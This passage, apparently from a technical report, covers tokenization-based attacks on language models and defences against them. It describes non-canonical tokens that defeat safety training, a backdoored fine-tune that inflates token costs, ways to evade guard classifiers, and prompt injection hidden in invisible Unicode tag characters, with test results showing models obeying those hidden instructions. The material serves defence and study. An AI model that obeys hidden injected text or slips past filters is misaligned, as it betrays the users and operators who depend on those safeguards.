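| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

This is good evidence that the models generalized, having learned enough about how entries spell words to understand combinations they had hardly ever seen in training. But the averages hide large differences between tests. With random splits, Qwen's score fell only from 86.4 to 84.6 on a set of science questions, but from 72.4 to 55.6 on a test of what pronouns refer to.

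The models could recover a word from an unusual split, but they did not reliably recognize it as correctly spelled. Llama-3.1-8B repeated such words correctly about nine times in ten, before and after instruction tuning. When Zheng and colleagues showed it a real misspelling and an unusual split of the correct word and asked which was misspelled, it did little better than guessing.

Before instruction tuning, models tended to imitate the apparent misspellings and produce nonsense. Afterwards, they answered fluently, but this depended on a clear separation between the prompt and the reply. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model without a chat template, the share of common English words in its replies to character-level prompts fell from 79% to 7%. The turn markers apparently help the model answer a strangely written message without copying its style.

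A model sometimes performs better on a non-canonical sequence. Llama-3.1-8B solved 36.5% of addition and subtraction problems with ten-digit numbers when the tokenizer grouped the digits from the left as usual, and 70.2% when the digits were in groups of three from the right. An operator who tests a model on one token sequence therefore can't assume that the results hold for another sequence that encodes the same text.

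Results outside English are worse. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages on six tasks. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.7% of its normal performance, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. These losses largely persisted when the non-canonical sequences were about as long as the canonical ones, so longer prompts do not explain most of them. The Llama loss is roughly twice what Zheng and colleagues measured on the same model, but the two studies also used different tasks and sampling methods, so language is only part of the explanation. English was still comparatively stable within the multilingual study.

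Random splits are also an easier test than splits chosen by an attacker. Renato Geh and colleagues found that selected non-canonical sequences can defeat a model's safety training without changing the text of a request (*Adversarial Tokenization*, 2025, cited in Steger, Li and colleagues, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, 2026). This attack requires control of the token ids, so an API that accepts only strings blocks it for outsiders.

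Training on varied splits can make models less sensitive to how text is split. Steger and colleagues found that it improved resistance to both random and selected token sequences without lowering accuracy on canonical ones. Ghosh and Jyothi also recommend such training, but their results support it less clearly. Their best version raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical prompts and from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly split ones. The relative gap stayed at about 8.6%, so the model improved at the task without becoming less sensitive to splitting.

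### Paying for extra tokens

Non-canonical output can also cost a model's operator money. In *FragToken*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a company that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model. The contractor secretly trains the model to write its replies in shorter tokens, without changing the tokenizer or needing further access. A language model does a round of computation for each token it generates, so every ordinary request then costs more to answer.

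Four altered open models used more tokens in their replies than the canonical encoding of the same text. Averaged over three benchmarks, the ratio of actual to canonical token count was 2.46 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.23 for Yi-1.5-9B, 2.09 for Falcon3-7B and 1.99 for OLMo-2-7B. It was 1.00 for the original models. In one example, an altered model used 19 tokens for "She is as beautiful as a rainbow.", which takes eight tokens in the canonical encoding.

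In a separate test with 50 prompts, the altered Llama model generated 2.56 times as many tokens as the original and took 2.44 times as long, although its replies had 10.3% fewer characters. Its average benchmark accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 80.4%, so an operator might not notice anything wrong with the answers. Accuracy in school mathematics fell more, from 84.5% to 78.5%.

Five automated checks for odd prompts, repetitive replies and unusual internal activity did not help, together flagging 18% of the altered model's exchanges and 22% of the original's. None compared the number of generated tokens with the canonical number, which is the most direct test and easy for whoever runs the model. Token counts vary a little in unaltered models too. Chatzi and colleagues found differences of up to 15% between tokenizations of the same German output, but a threshold above that would still catch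 a doubling.

The operator can also prevent non-canonical output by having the server reject any next token that would make the sequence non-canonical. Chatzi et al. and Vieira et al. developed this idea independently. In German translation with a Llama model, it increased the time per token from 0.019 to 0.020 seconds and changed the quality score from 0.72 to 0.70, a difference within the margin of error. On a model altered to use extra tokens, it would bring the ratio back to 1 by definition. Wang et al. did not test how it would affect the quality of such a model's replies.

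### What a text log leaves out

If the shop's assistant sends a parcel to the wrong address, an investigator may want to know which tokens the model received. The investigator can't determine this from a log that stores only text, because many token sequences decode to the same text. Encoding the logged text again produces the canonical sequence, which may differ from the one the model received.

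This matters most for a forged marker, because the attack's success can depend on how the marker was encoded, which a text log doesn't record. A marker's encoding can also change between turns. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a control marker that leaked into a reply's text and was encoded as ordinary subwords on the next turn, because the server had rebuilt the prompt from text.

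Other software can alter the text itself before the model reads it again. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains that a server may parse a tool call into a data object and later write it back as text with different spacing or with its errors corrected. Different programs may also use different chat templates for the same model. Some systems instead replace parts of a new request with token ids saved from earlier calls. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) notes that if the saved ids differ from those in the request, the model receives a different prompt from the one that was sent.

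The remedy is to log the token ids of the full prompt and the reply at the model server, after all these steps. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM returns both when a request sets `return_token_ids` to true. Its developers added the option for reinforcement learning, where the training software needs the exact tokens the model generated, but investigators can use the same record. The log should also identify the tokenizer version, because ids are meaningless without the matching vocabulary. Anyone with that tokenizer can recover the text from the ids, so the log needs the same privacy protection as the messages.

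Customers of hosted models often cannot keep such a log. Chatzi and colleagues found that the APIs for several OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models returned only the text and a token count. Microsoft's documentation for Agent Lightning, its agent-training software, also lists token ids as missing from OpenAI's public API. Customers can tell from a count that a reply used more tokens than expected, but not which tokens it used. In the toy vocabulary, for example, the sequences 2, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 both contain three tokens and decode to "abab".

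## When the filter and the model read different tokens

Suppose the shop puts a guard model in front of its assistant to check the courier's tracking page for injected instructions. A guard model often has its own tokenizer, so the page becomes two token sequences, each canonical for the tokenizer that produced it. The fourth guarantee, that a filter reads what the model reads, can then fail even though both tokenizers work correctly.

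### Two pipelines for one text

Both programs put a text *x* through a normalizer N, a tokenizer T and a length limit L, and then apply a learned function. With *f* for the guard model's function and *m* for the assistant's:

verdict = *f*(L₁(T₁(N₁(*x*))))

reply = *m*(L₂(T₂(N₂(*x*))))

The guard model's verdict depends only on the token ids that remain after the length limit is applied. If two texts have the same remaining ids, they get the same verdict, however good *f* is. That verdict can be right for both only if both are harmless or both are attacks.

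A length limit easily breaks this condition. A guard model that reads only the opening of a page can't distinguish two tracking pages with the same opening and different endings. A normalizer can also break the condition by removing a difference that still reaches the assistant.

A guard model doesn't need the same tokenizer as the model it protects, as long as its own tokenizer loses no information. For example, BPE and Unigram split the toy word "abab" differently, but both sequences decode to the same text. The guard model may still not have learned to recognise a word from the pieces its tokenizer produces. Some tokenizers do lose information, because they replace anything outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token.

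The assistant's normalizer can also merge texts that the guard model treats as different. If only the assistant's normalizer lowercases its input, two spellings that differ only in case give the assistant the same ids but may get different verdicts from the guard model, and an outsider needs only one spelling that passes. Invisible and look-alike characters can cause similar disagreements. An operator can avoid this mismatch in normalization by giving the guard model the assistant's normalized text.

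The shop can use the guard model's verdict to judge the assistant's input only if the guard model reads all of that input and the normalizers preserve the same distinctions. The tokenizers can differ, and so can the learned functions, as long as the guard model's function *f* recognises the attacks that the assistant's function *m* would follow. Only experiments can show how often it does.

Network security had this problem before language models did. A web application firewall parses each incoming request to decide whether it is safe, and the server behind it parses the request again. If they parse the boundary between two requests differently, the firewall can approve one request while the server carries out another. SpecterOps' *Tokenization Confusion* (2025) compares Prompt Guard, Meta's small classifier for prompt attacks, to such a firewall. But engineers can often use the written standards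 for web protocols to establish which parser is wrong and fix it, while no standard defines how a language model should interpret a paragraph. Even if operators align the normalizers, tokenizers and length limits, the filter and the model may still interpret the same text differently because of what each learned in training.

### How much text the filter covers

Length limits are the easiest difference to check. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens, so Meta's documentation page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, advises developers to split longer prompts and scan the segments in parallel. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) describes a commercial competitor that drops the end of a 1,001-character prompt.

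The same number of tokens can cover different amounts of text, depending on the tokenizer. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that 100 random token sequences from DeBERTa, the model family that Prompt Guard builds on, needed 1.73 times as many tokens under the tokenizer of Llama Guard, Meta's larger safety classifier. Random sequences make unusual text, so the ratio may differ for the courier's page, but the difference is a good reason to compare limits in characters.

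Splitting a page could also cut an injected instruction in two. A page of 2,000 tokens fits into four segments if they don't overlap. If each segment instead starts 256 tokens after the previous one, every passage of up to 256 tokens falls whole into at least one segment, but the page needs seven. With a false-positive rate of 1% per segment, a harmless page could then set off an alarm up to 7% of the time.

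### Broken words, scattered phrases and weak classifiers

A guard model can cover the whole text and still miss an attack, for reasons that people often run together.

In a segmentation mismatch, the classifier's tokenizer breaks up a word that the main model still understands. Zheng and colleagues found that large models cope fairly well with unusual splits. A small classifier, however, may need to receive a suspicious word as the token it learned. TokenBreak, an attack published in 2025, showed that altered text can mislead some classifiers while its target still understands it. A classifier's vulnerability depended on its tokenizer family, and Unigram models were not affected. Defenders can therefore judge a classifier's exposure by looking up its tokenizer, without running an attack. The families likely differ because Unigram compares whole segmentations of a word, whereas BPE and WordPiece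 build one through a series of local choices.

In 2023, "token smuggling" meant splitting a forbidden phrase into pieces for the model to put together, so that no filter ever received it whole. The technique has little to do with tokens, because a filter that compared plain characters would also miss the phrase. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the same problem as a reconstruction attack, in which an attacker scatters the parts of a harmful request through harmless text.

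A small classifier may also lack a capability that a large model has, such as understanding a foreign language. Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, and Meta had no multilingual base model for the smaller one. The smaller version's AUC, the probability that it scores a random attack above a random harmless text, is 0.995 in English and 0.942 across several languages. The larger version's AUC is 0.998 in English and 0.995 across several languages.

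Retraining the classifier with a different tokenizer, and changing nothing else, would help tell these failures apart. The classifier might now recognise the broken word, because the word would arrive as a token it was trained on. The scattered phrase would still be scattered, and the classifier would still perform poorly in a language where it had too little training. Only the segmentation mismatch is a tokenizer failure, so an operator should expect a new tokenizer to fix only that.

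### Changing the classifier's tokenizer

According to the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, Meta modified the tokenizer of Prompt Guard 2 to resist fragmented tokens and inserted whitespace. On a private benchmark of direct jailbreaks, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of attacks. The new 86M version caught 97.5%, and the 22M version caught 88.7%.

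This is a large improvement, but Meta credits it to a new loss function, which penalises overconfidence on harmless prompts. Meta reports no separate test of the tokenizer, so readers can't tell from these figures how much it contributed. The change also limits what defenders can conclude from TokenBreak, because both versions of Prompt Guard build on DeBERTa models with Unigram tokenizers, and Meta still saw a need to make the tokenization more robust.

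The model card also reports that on AgentDojo, at a 3% loss of usefulness, the 86M version prevented 81.2% of attacks, up from 67.6% for its predecessor. Three competing classifiers prevented between 12.9% and 22.2%. The 22M version prevented 78.4% and took 19.3 milliseconds per 512 tokens, compared with 92.4 for the 86M version. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues write that Meta uses LlamaFirewall, a package that includes Prompt Guard 2, in production.

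An outside comparison is less flattering. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested several detectors on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. One was a probe on a language model's internal vectors. The table gives percentages:

| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 27.4 | 28.9 | 3.0 |
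| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 7.1 | 60.0 | 4.4 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B, strict threshold | 53.1 | 59.5 | 3.7 |

Prompt Guard 2 rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed most of the indirect injections, which are the kind the courier's page might contain. Meta designed it to detect explicit, known attack patterns, so it is unlikely to flag an instruction that reads like an ordinary request.

*Semalith v1.4* reports the opposite problem, with Prompt Guard 2 flagging 96% of harmless agent prompts. The paper comes from a competitor, but its test data also differs from Fomin's. Its 208 harmless prompts come from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, while Fomin's include general questions and office emails. A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless texts were tested, so the shop should measure its own rate on real tracking pages.

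Small tests can mislead in the same way. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026), Prompt Guard missed 4 of 15 injections, including one that split its payload into parts. A classifier from ProtectAI missed only one and flagged none of 20 harmless inputs, so it looked like the best choice. On Fomin's far larger collection, ProtectAI's classifier caught only 8% of indirect injections.

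A tokenizer can also help detect disguised text. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses the number of characters per token as an easily computed sign of disguise, because BPE splits character patterns that were rare in its training data into many short tokens. In the toy vocabulary, "abab" has four characters per token, while a text that breaks into single letters has one. An operator can use this measure to hold back text that the classifier probably can't read. The check could also flag harmless text in languages that the tokenizer handles poorly, and it would miss a phrase scattered among ordinary words.

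### Sharing the main model's tokenizer

A guard model with the same normalizer and tokenizer as the main model removes the segmentation mismatch. In the simplest case, the main model is also the guard. If the operator can read the scores the main model gives to possible next tokens, *SelfGrader* (2026) has that model judge a request before answering it. Otherwise, a separate language model judges the request.

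The judge receives the request inside another prompt, so the shop needs to encode that prompt safely too. If the shop encodes outside text correctly for the assistant but runs the special-token matcher on the judge's prompt, a forged marker could reach the judge as a reserved id. An injection might also persuade the judge.

Fomin's comparison shows that two detectors with the same tokenizer can perform very differently. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, and the probe used the same model's internal vectors. The judge caught 7.1% of indirect injections and the probe caught 53.1%, at similar false-positive rates. Because both used the same tokenizer, the gap must come from what happens after tokenization.

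Some of it came from the wording of the judge's instructions. On a smaller set of 10,054 prompts, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on which of four versions of the instructions it used. With the version that reached 93%, it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so no mail assistant could use it. With the best practical version, the judge caught 46.0% while flagging 3.5% of harmless prompts. The probe caught 68.2% while flagging the same share of harmless prompts.

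Cost is another obstacle. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a judge as capable as the main model could double the cost of each request. A smaller model from the same family is cheaper and may share the tokenizer, but the judge would again be less capable than the main model.

### Reading the main model's activations

A probe reads activations, the vectors that the main model has already computed from its own token ids. The probe and the model therefore always share the same normalizer, tokenizer and chat template, and only the probe's learned function can go wrong. McKenzie et al., in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probes performed comparably to medium-sized language-model monitors with about a millionth of the computation. The shop could use such a probe only if it hosted the assistant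 itself, because a strings-only API doesn't return activations.

Length can also cause errors inside the learned function. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, where harmless code diluted the signal. Their preferred design averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks, though its training included no long prompts, and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

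That probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Sending the most uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though with wide error bars. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. But the preferred probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

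*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examines a different weakness in probes for prompt injection. Researchers usually train these probes on runs in which an agent reads an injection, and use other moments from the same runs as harmless examples. The probe can then learn when injections tend to arrive, or how long the text is. A baseline that used only seven numbers about position and length, and nothing from the model, reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98.

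Kale and Vishwanath tested probes on the same moment of the same task without the injection, and on harmless notices formatted like attacks. Across six open models, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean moments and 98% of the notices. Adding both kinds of example to the training data reduced these rates to 17% and 11%.

These false alarms cost money, because a flagged tool result usually goes to a slower second check. If 1% of a million tool results contained attacks, the standard probe would trigger 315,000 checks and the improved one 74,000. At one second each, the checks would take about 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 with the improved one. Even with the improved probe, at most about one in seven flagged results would contain an attack.

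The improvement carried over only partly to applications outside the probes' training data. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool results from the training applications, the improved probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in those applications and 82% in new ones. A simple text filter, trained on the same data but without access to the model, caught 38% in new applications. When the threshold was set using the new application's own traffic, the filter caught 87% and the probe caught 74%. Matching the main model's tokens exactly did not give the probe a consistent advantage over a filter that only counted words.

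Fomin found a similar weakness by leaving whole datasets out of training. The AUC of a probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 to 0.912, and the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models. A low average false-positive rate can also mislead, because the rate varies between datasets. The activation classifier in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) flagged between 1.1% and 1.4% of harmless prompts on four models. It flagged up to 6.1% of those in Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and none in the code and school mathematics sets.

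### Checking the output

No input filter is guaranteed to recognise a phrase that only the model puts together. An output filter is more likely to catch it, because the whole phrase often appears in the reply.

Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers scattered a request across the prompt, then had the model disguise its answer so that the reply looked harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which keeps judging the reply together with the prompt as the model writes it. They then reduced the cost by screening all traffic with a probe and sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier:

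| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is much better established than the gain in security. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. At the earlier rate, they would have found about four, so the difference could be chance. In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1%. The tests concerned dangerous weapons information, where the harm comes from the reply itself.

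Some guard models judge a reply token by token, so the operator can stop an unsafe one early. Training them requires a label for each token. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes generating several continuations from each point in a reply and checking whether they turn out unsafe. A large language model then judges the text up to that point without guessing what follows. If both methods find it unsafe, the token at that point and all later ones are labeled unsafe.

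For an agent, the output also includes its actions. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that checking the model's response helped recover from overly strict input filters, which often flagged technical documentation because it contains commands. The full set of defences still flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts and kept 94.3% of normal task performance.

The shop's problem is easier than most because its riskiest outputs are structured tool calls. Before the assistant changes a delivery address, ordinary code can compare the new address with one the customer confirmed on a separate form. This check doesn't depend on how any tokenizer split the courier's page, or on whether a classifier classified it correctly.

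## Unicode normalization and invisible characters

A new delivery address can look identical on screen to the one the customer confirmed and still be a different string when the shop's code compares them. A page can also contain characters that take up no space on screen. Both are problems for the fifth guarantee, that a reviewer sees every character the model receives and that identical-looking text gives the same token ids.

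### Two spellings of one letter

Unicode gives each character a number called a code point, usually written in hexadecimal after "U+". The letter é can be written as the single code point U+00E9 or as a plain e, U+0065, followed by a combining accent, U+0301. The two versions look the same on screen but have different bytes, so a tokenizer that doesn't normalize its input gives them different token ids.

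Normalization converts equivalent strings to the same sequence of characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025), part of the Unicode standard, defines four forms, of which NFC and NFKC matter most here. NFC breaks each character into its parts, puts any accents in a fixed order and then recombines them. It merges only canonical equivalents, which represent the same character and should always look the same. NFKC also replaces compatibility equivalents, variants that may look different, such as ligatures, superscripts and circled digits.

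| Text | Code points | UTF-8 bytes | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é, composed | U+00E9 | 195, 169 | U+00E9 | U+00E9 |
| é, decomposed | U+0065, U+0301 | 101, 204, 129 | U+00E9 | U+00E9 |
| "fi" ligature | U+FB01 | 239, 172, 129 | U+FB01 | U+0066, U+0069 |
| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | 208, 176 | U+0430 | U+0430 |

Unicode normalization merges different encodings of the same character, regardless of what the character looks like. The "fi" ligature is a single character that stands for f followed by i. NFC keeps it, and NFKC splits it into the two letters. The Cyrillic а looks like the Latin a (U+0061) in most fonts, but neither form changes it because it is a different letter.

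NFKC can damage ordinary text. It turns 10² into 102 and 1¼ inches into 11⁄4 inches. The Unicode Consortium warns developers not to apply it blindly to arbitrary text. NFC is much safer for text that a model will read.

Joining normalized strings can produce a string that isn't normalized. If one string ends in a plain e and the next begins with a combining accent, each is in NFC, but the joined text is not. Software that builds a message from several strings therefore has to normalize the message after joining them.

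### Comparing text by appearance

Unicode has a separate tool for look-alike letters. Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), includes a data file that maps characters to a common representative, called a prototype. For example, the Cyrillic а maps to the Latin a, and the single letter œ maps to o followed by e. The file maps about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

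A program uses the file to compute a skeleton for each string. For text that runs from left to right, this takes four steps:

1. Break accented letters into their parts.
2. Delete the characters that normally have no visible form.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Break accented letters into their parts again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. For example, "paypal" in Latin letters and "paypal" with a Cyrillic а have different bytes but the same skeleton. The shop could use this to check links on the courier's page. If a link's domain has the same skeleton as the courier's real domain but different characters, the link is probably a forgery.

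The skeleton is only for comparison, and the model should never receive it in place of the text. The digit 1 maps to the letter l, so parcel A1 would become parcel Al. The mappings are also based on how characters look, whereas NFKC is based on what they mean. NFKC turns the old-fashioned long s into an ordinary s, but the data file maps it to f.

This method is less useful in longer text because it raises false alarms. The file pairs so many Latin and Cyrillic letters that the method flags many harmless words in both alphabets, such as "scope", which has an exact Cyrillic look-alike. The comparison works well against a short list of names that somebody might imitate, but the shop can't use it to judge whether a whole page in Russian is suspicious.

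An operator therefore can't meet the second half of the fifth guarantee for general text. Giving every pair of look-alikes the same token ids would merge letters that readers of Russian or Greek need to distinguish.

### Characters with nothing to display

The Unicode standard requires some characters to be invisible. If a font has no shape for a Devanagari letter, software should show a box so that the reader knows something is missing, but for a default-ignorable character it should show nothing. The Unicode Consortium gives the zero-width joiner as an example. This character only changes how its neighbours connect, so a box in its place would be misleading.

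The default-ignorable characters that matter for language models include zero-width characters and variation selectors. Zero-width characters control line breaks and the joining of letters. A variation selector follows a character and determines which version of it is displayed, such as a coloured emoji or a plain black symbol.

The third group is the tag block, a set of 97 characters that mirrors the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. It was designed to label the language of a text. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains that the scheme proved complicated and unnecessary, so the standard deprecated the characters in version 5.1. Unicode later restored all but one of them to build flag emoji, though security researchers often still call the block deprecated. A filter that deletes the whole block therefore breaks some valid text.

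NFKC leaves all three groups in place because it replaces a character only if the standard lists an equivalent, and these have none. This is useful for variation selectors. Normalization merges 1,002 Chinese characters with near-identical ones, but an author can preserve the difference with a variation selector, which survives normalization.

Another Unicode operation, NFKC_Casefold, does delete default-ignorable characters. It also converts capital letters to lower case, and the Unicode Consortium designed it for comparing identifiers such as usernames. A developer who reads that "normalization" removes hidden text should check which operation the advice refers to.

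### What reaches the model

Because byte-level tokenizers can encode any text, the model receives ids for an invisible character unless an earlier step deletes it.

Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, tested 130 invisible characters on ten tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-7B. Nine tokenizers produced ids for all 130. The tokenizer of T5-small, an older Google model, produced no ids for six of them. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, 106 of the characters added three or four tokens each, so hidden text can add many tokens to the model's input.

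With T5, each of the other 124 characters added exactly one token, probably the "unknown" token. If so, the model's input shows that a character was there but not which one, so the model can't read a message hidden in these characters.

The tokenizer files that publishers release with their models differ mainly in whether they apply NFC:

| Tokenizer | Change to the text before encoding | Two spellings of é | "fi" ligature | Tag characters |
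|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | NFC | Same ids | Kept | Kept |
| Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss | None | Different ids | Kept | Kept |
| Gemma 3 | Spaces become a visible marker | Different ids | Kept | Kept |
| T5 | A variant of NFKC | Same ids | Split into f and i | Probably "unknown" |

None of the newer tokenizers removes hidden text. Anyone who hosts a model can check this under "normalizer" in its tokenizer file. For a closed model, outsiders have to infer it from how the model behaves.

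Hidden characters also survive most of the steps before tokenization. Li and colleagues posted all 130 on Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and LinkedIn and recovered every one, although Reddit and LinkedIn stored some as escape codes. But PDF files preserved at most 20, depending on the font, and copying from Firefox's PDF viewer recovered none.

The same characters can enter training data. Of six public pipelines for cleaning training text, only the one for the Pile, a large open dataset, removed any of them, and it removed seven. This helps explain how a model could learn to read tag characters, though it doesn't prove that a particular model did.

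### Hidden instructions since 2022

Early research used invisible characters to make language software misread text that looked normal to people. In 2022, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues grouped such attacks into four kinds: invisible characters, look-alike characters, reordered text and deletions.

Tag characters could carry instructions that a model could read but its user couldn't see, as Riley Goodside publicly demonstrated in 2024. In August of that year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Microsoft Copilot, called ASCII smuggling, in which hidden text helped leak a user's personal information through a link in Copilot's reply. The attack shows that a model can write invisible characters as well as read them, so filtering only the input is not enough.

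Vendors have responded in different ways. The most recent comparison comes from a tool for teachers. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) hid an instruction in the text of homework assignments. If a student pasted the assignment into a chatbot, the model was supposed to add a reminder about honest work and end with a fixed phrase.

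By the end of July 2026, the hidden instruction had worked in all 12 trials on Claude, Gemini and Grok models and on the largest Qwen3 model, and never on the GPT-5 series. The published ratings also draw on earlier reports by other researchers, so they are not a pure measurement. A smaller set of tests around 5 August used newer models:

| Vendor | Model | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Chat product | No sign of the instruction |
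| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Chat product | Warned the user and did not obey |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash | API | Obeyed in all 6 trials each |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | API | Obeyed in all 6 trials |

Aiersilan and colleagues infer that OpenAI removes tag characters before the model receives them, and independent audits of ChatGPT reached the same conclusion. Google has stated that it does not consider this a security issue and does not plan to remove the characters for Gemini. Anthropic's model received the hidden text, and its reply to the user described the text and included a statement that the model had not acted on it, whereas Claude 3 and 4 followed the hidden instructions.

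These tests are the best available evidence for late 2026, but they don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. They also used a harmless instruction. A model that follows a hidden instruction to add a reminder about honesty might still refuse one to send money.

A person who checks the courier's tracking page before the assistant reads it can't see hidden text, and no improvement to the model can fix that. Removing the hidden characters, or at least reporting them, protects this reviewer as well as the model. Google's position is easier to defend if only the model needs protecting, because the courier can also put a visible instruction on the page, and a model that resists injected instructions should resist them in any characters.

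OpenAI's filter misses some invisible characters. When Li and colleagues asked three free chat products to repeat text containing their 130 invisible characters, ChatGPT returned 32, while DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat returned all 130. The test can't show whether the missing characters disappeared before the text reached the model or after the model responded.

The hidden instruction also failed on Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout and some Mistral models. Aiersilan and colleagues attribute this to tokenizers that lose the tag characters. That explanation is doubtful for Llama 3, because its byte-level tokenizer has no normalizer that could delete them. The hosting company may have filtered the text, or the model may have received the characters but failed to interpret them, and a reply that ignores the instruction would look the same in each case.

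### The Reverse CAPTCHA experiment

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, March 2026) measured more systematically how often models follow hidden text. The study used 30 trivia questions, and each prompt contained a hidden instruction to reply with a specific wrong word. A response counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one.

The experiment hid the instruction in two ways, with tag characters and with patterns of two zero-width characters. It also varied how much help the model got, across four levels. At the first level, the prompt didn't mention hidden text. At the second, the system message listed the code points involved, and at the third, it explained the whole encoding. The fourth level kept that explanation but made the hidden text sound like an attack by adding an order to ignore all previous instructions.

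Two encodings at four levels, plus a control without hidden text, gave 270 test cases. Graves ran them on five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 responses. The table shows compliance over all the cases with hidden text:

| Model | Without the tool (%) | With the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7 | 51.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8 | 49.2 |
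| GPT-5.2 | 0.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.6 |

The tool made such a difference because decoding hidden text is a simple programming task. A model that can't work out the pattern directly can write a few lines of code to decode the text. The responses that complied usually contained such code.

These averages overstate the danger from the courier's page, because most of the cases included hints about the hidden text, and an outsider who controls only a web page can't add a hint to the shop's system message. Without hints, compliance was at most 1.1% when models had no tool and between 0% and 11% when they did. With hints and the tool, Claude Opus 4 followed tag characters every time. An attacker who also controls a tool's description might be able to supply such hints.

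The results seem to conflict with those of Aiersilan and colleagues, whose hidden instruction always worked on Claude 4 without a hint. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The teacher's instruction asked the model to add something to its reply, which it could do while also doing the homework. The trivia instruction competed with the user's question, and a response that contained both answers didn't count. Chat products may also give the model tools that the plain API lacks. A real attacker would presumably choose an instruction that fits in with the visible task, so the low rates without hints are not a safe upper limit on how often an attack would work.

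How well each encoding worked varied by vendor. With hints and the tool, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. A filter that deletes tag characters before they reach the model would explain this better than Graves's suggestion that the tokenizers may differ, because Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's tokenizers produce ids for all the invisible characters they tried. Such a filter would also fit the lack of response from later GPT-5 models.

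Claude Sonnet 4 complied more often when the hidden text sounded like an attack (59.6%) than when it was a plain request (43.7%), and Graves suggests that the commanding tone may have helped. This comparison is misleading because every attack-style case included a full explanation of the encoding, while a third of the plain cases had no hint, and that difference could account for the increase. For Claude Opus 4, the attack wording lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% despite the extra help, which is better evidence that the model had learned to resist such language.

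### Clean first, then check

Software should clean the text before a filter checks it, then pass exactly the checked text to the model. If the cleaning happens after the check, the filter has approved a text that the model never receives.

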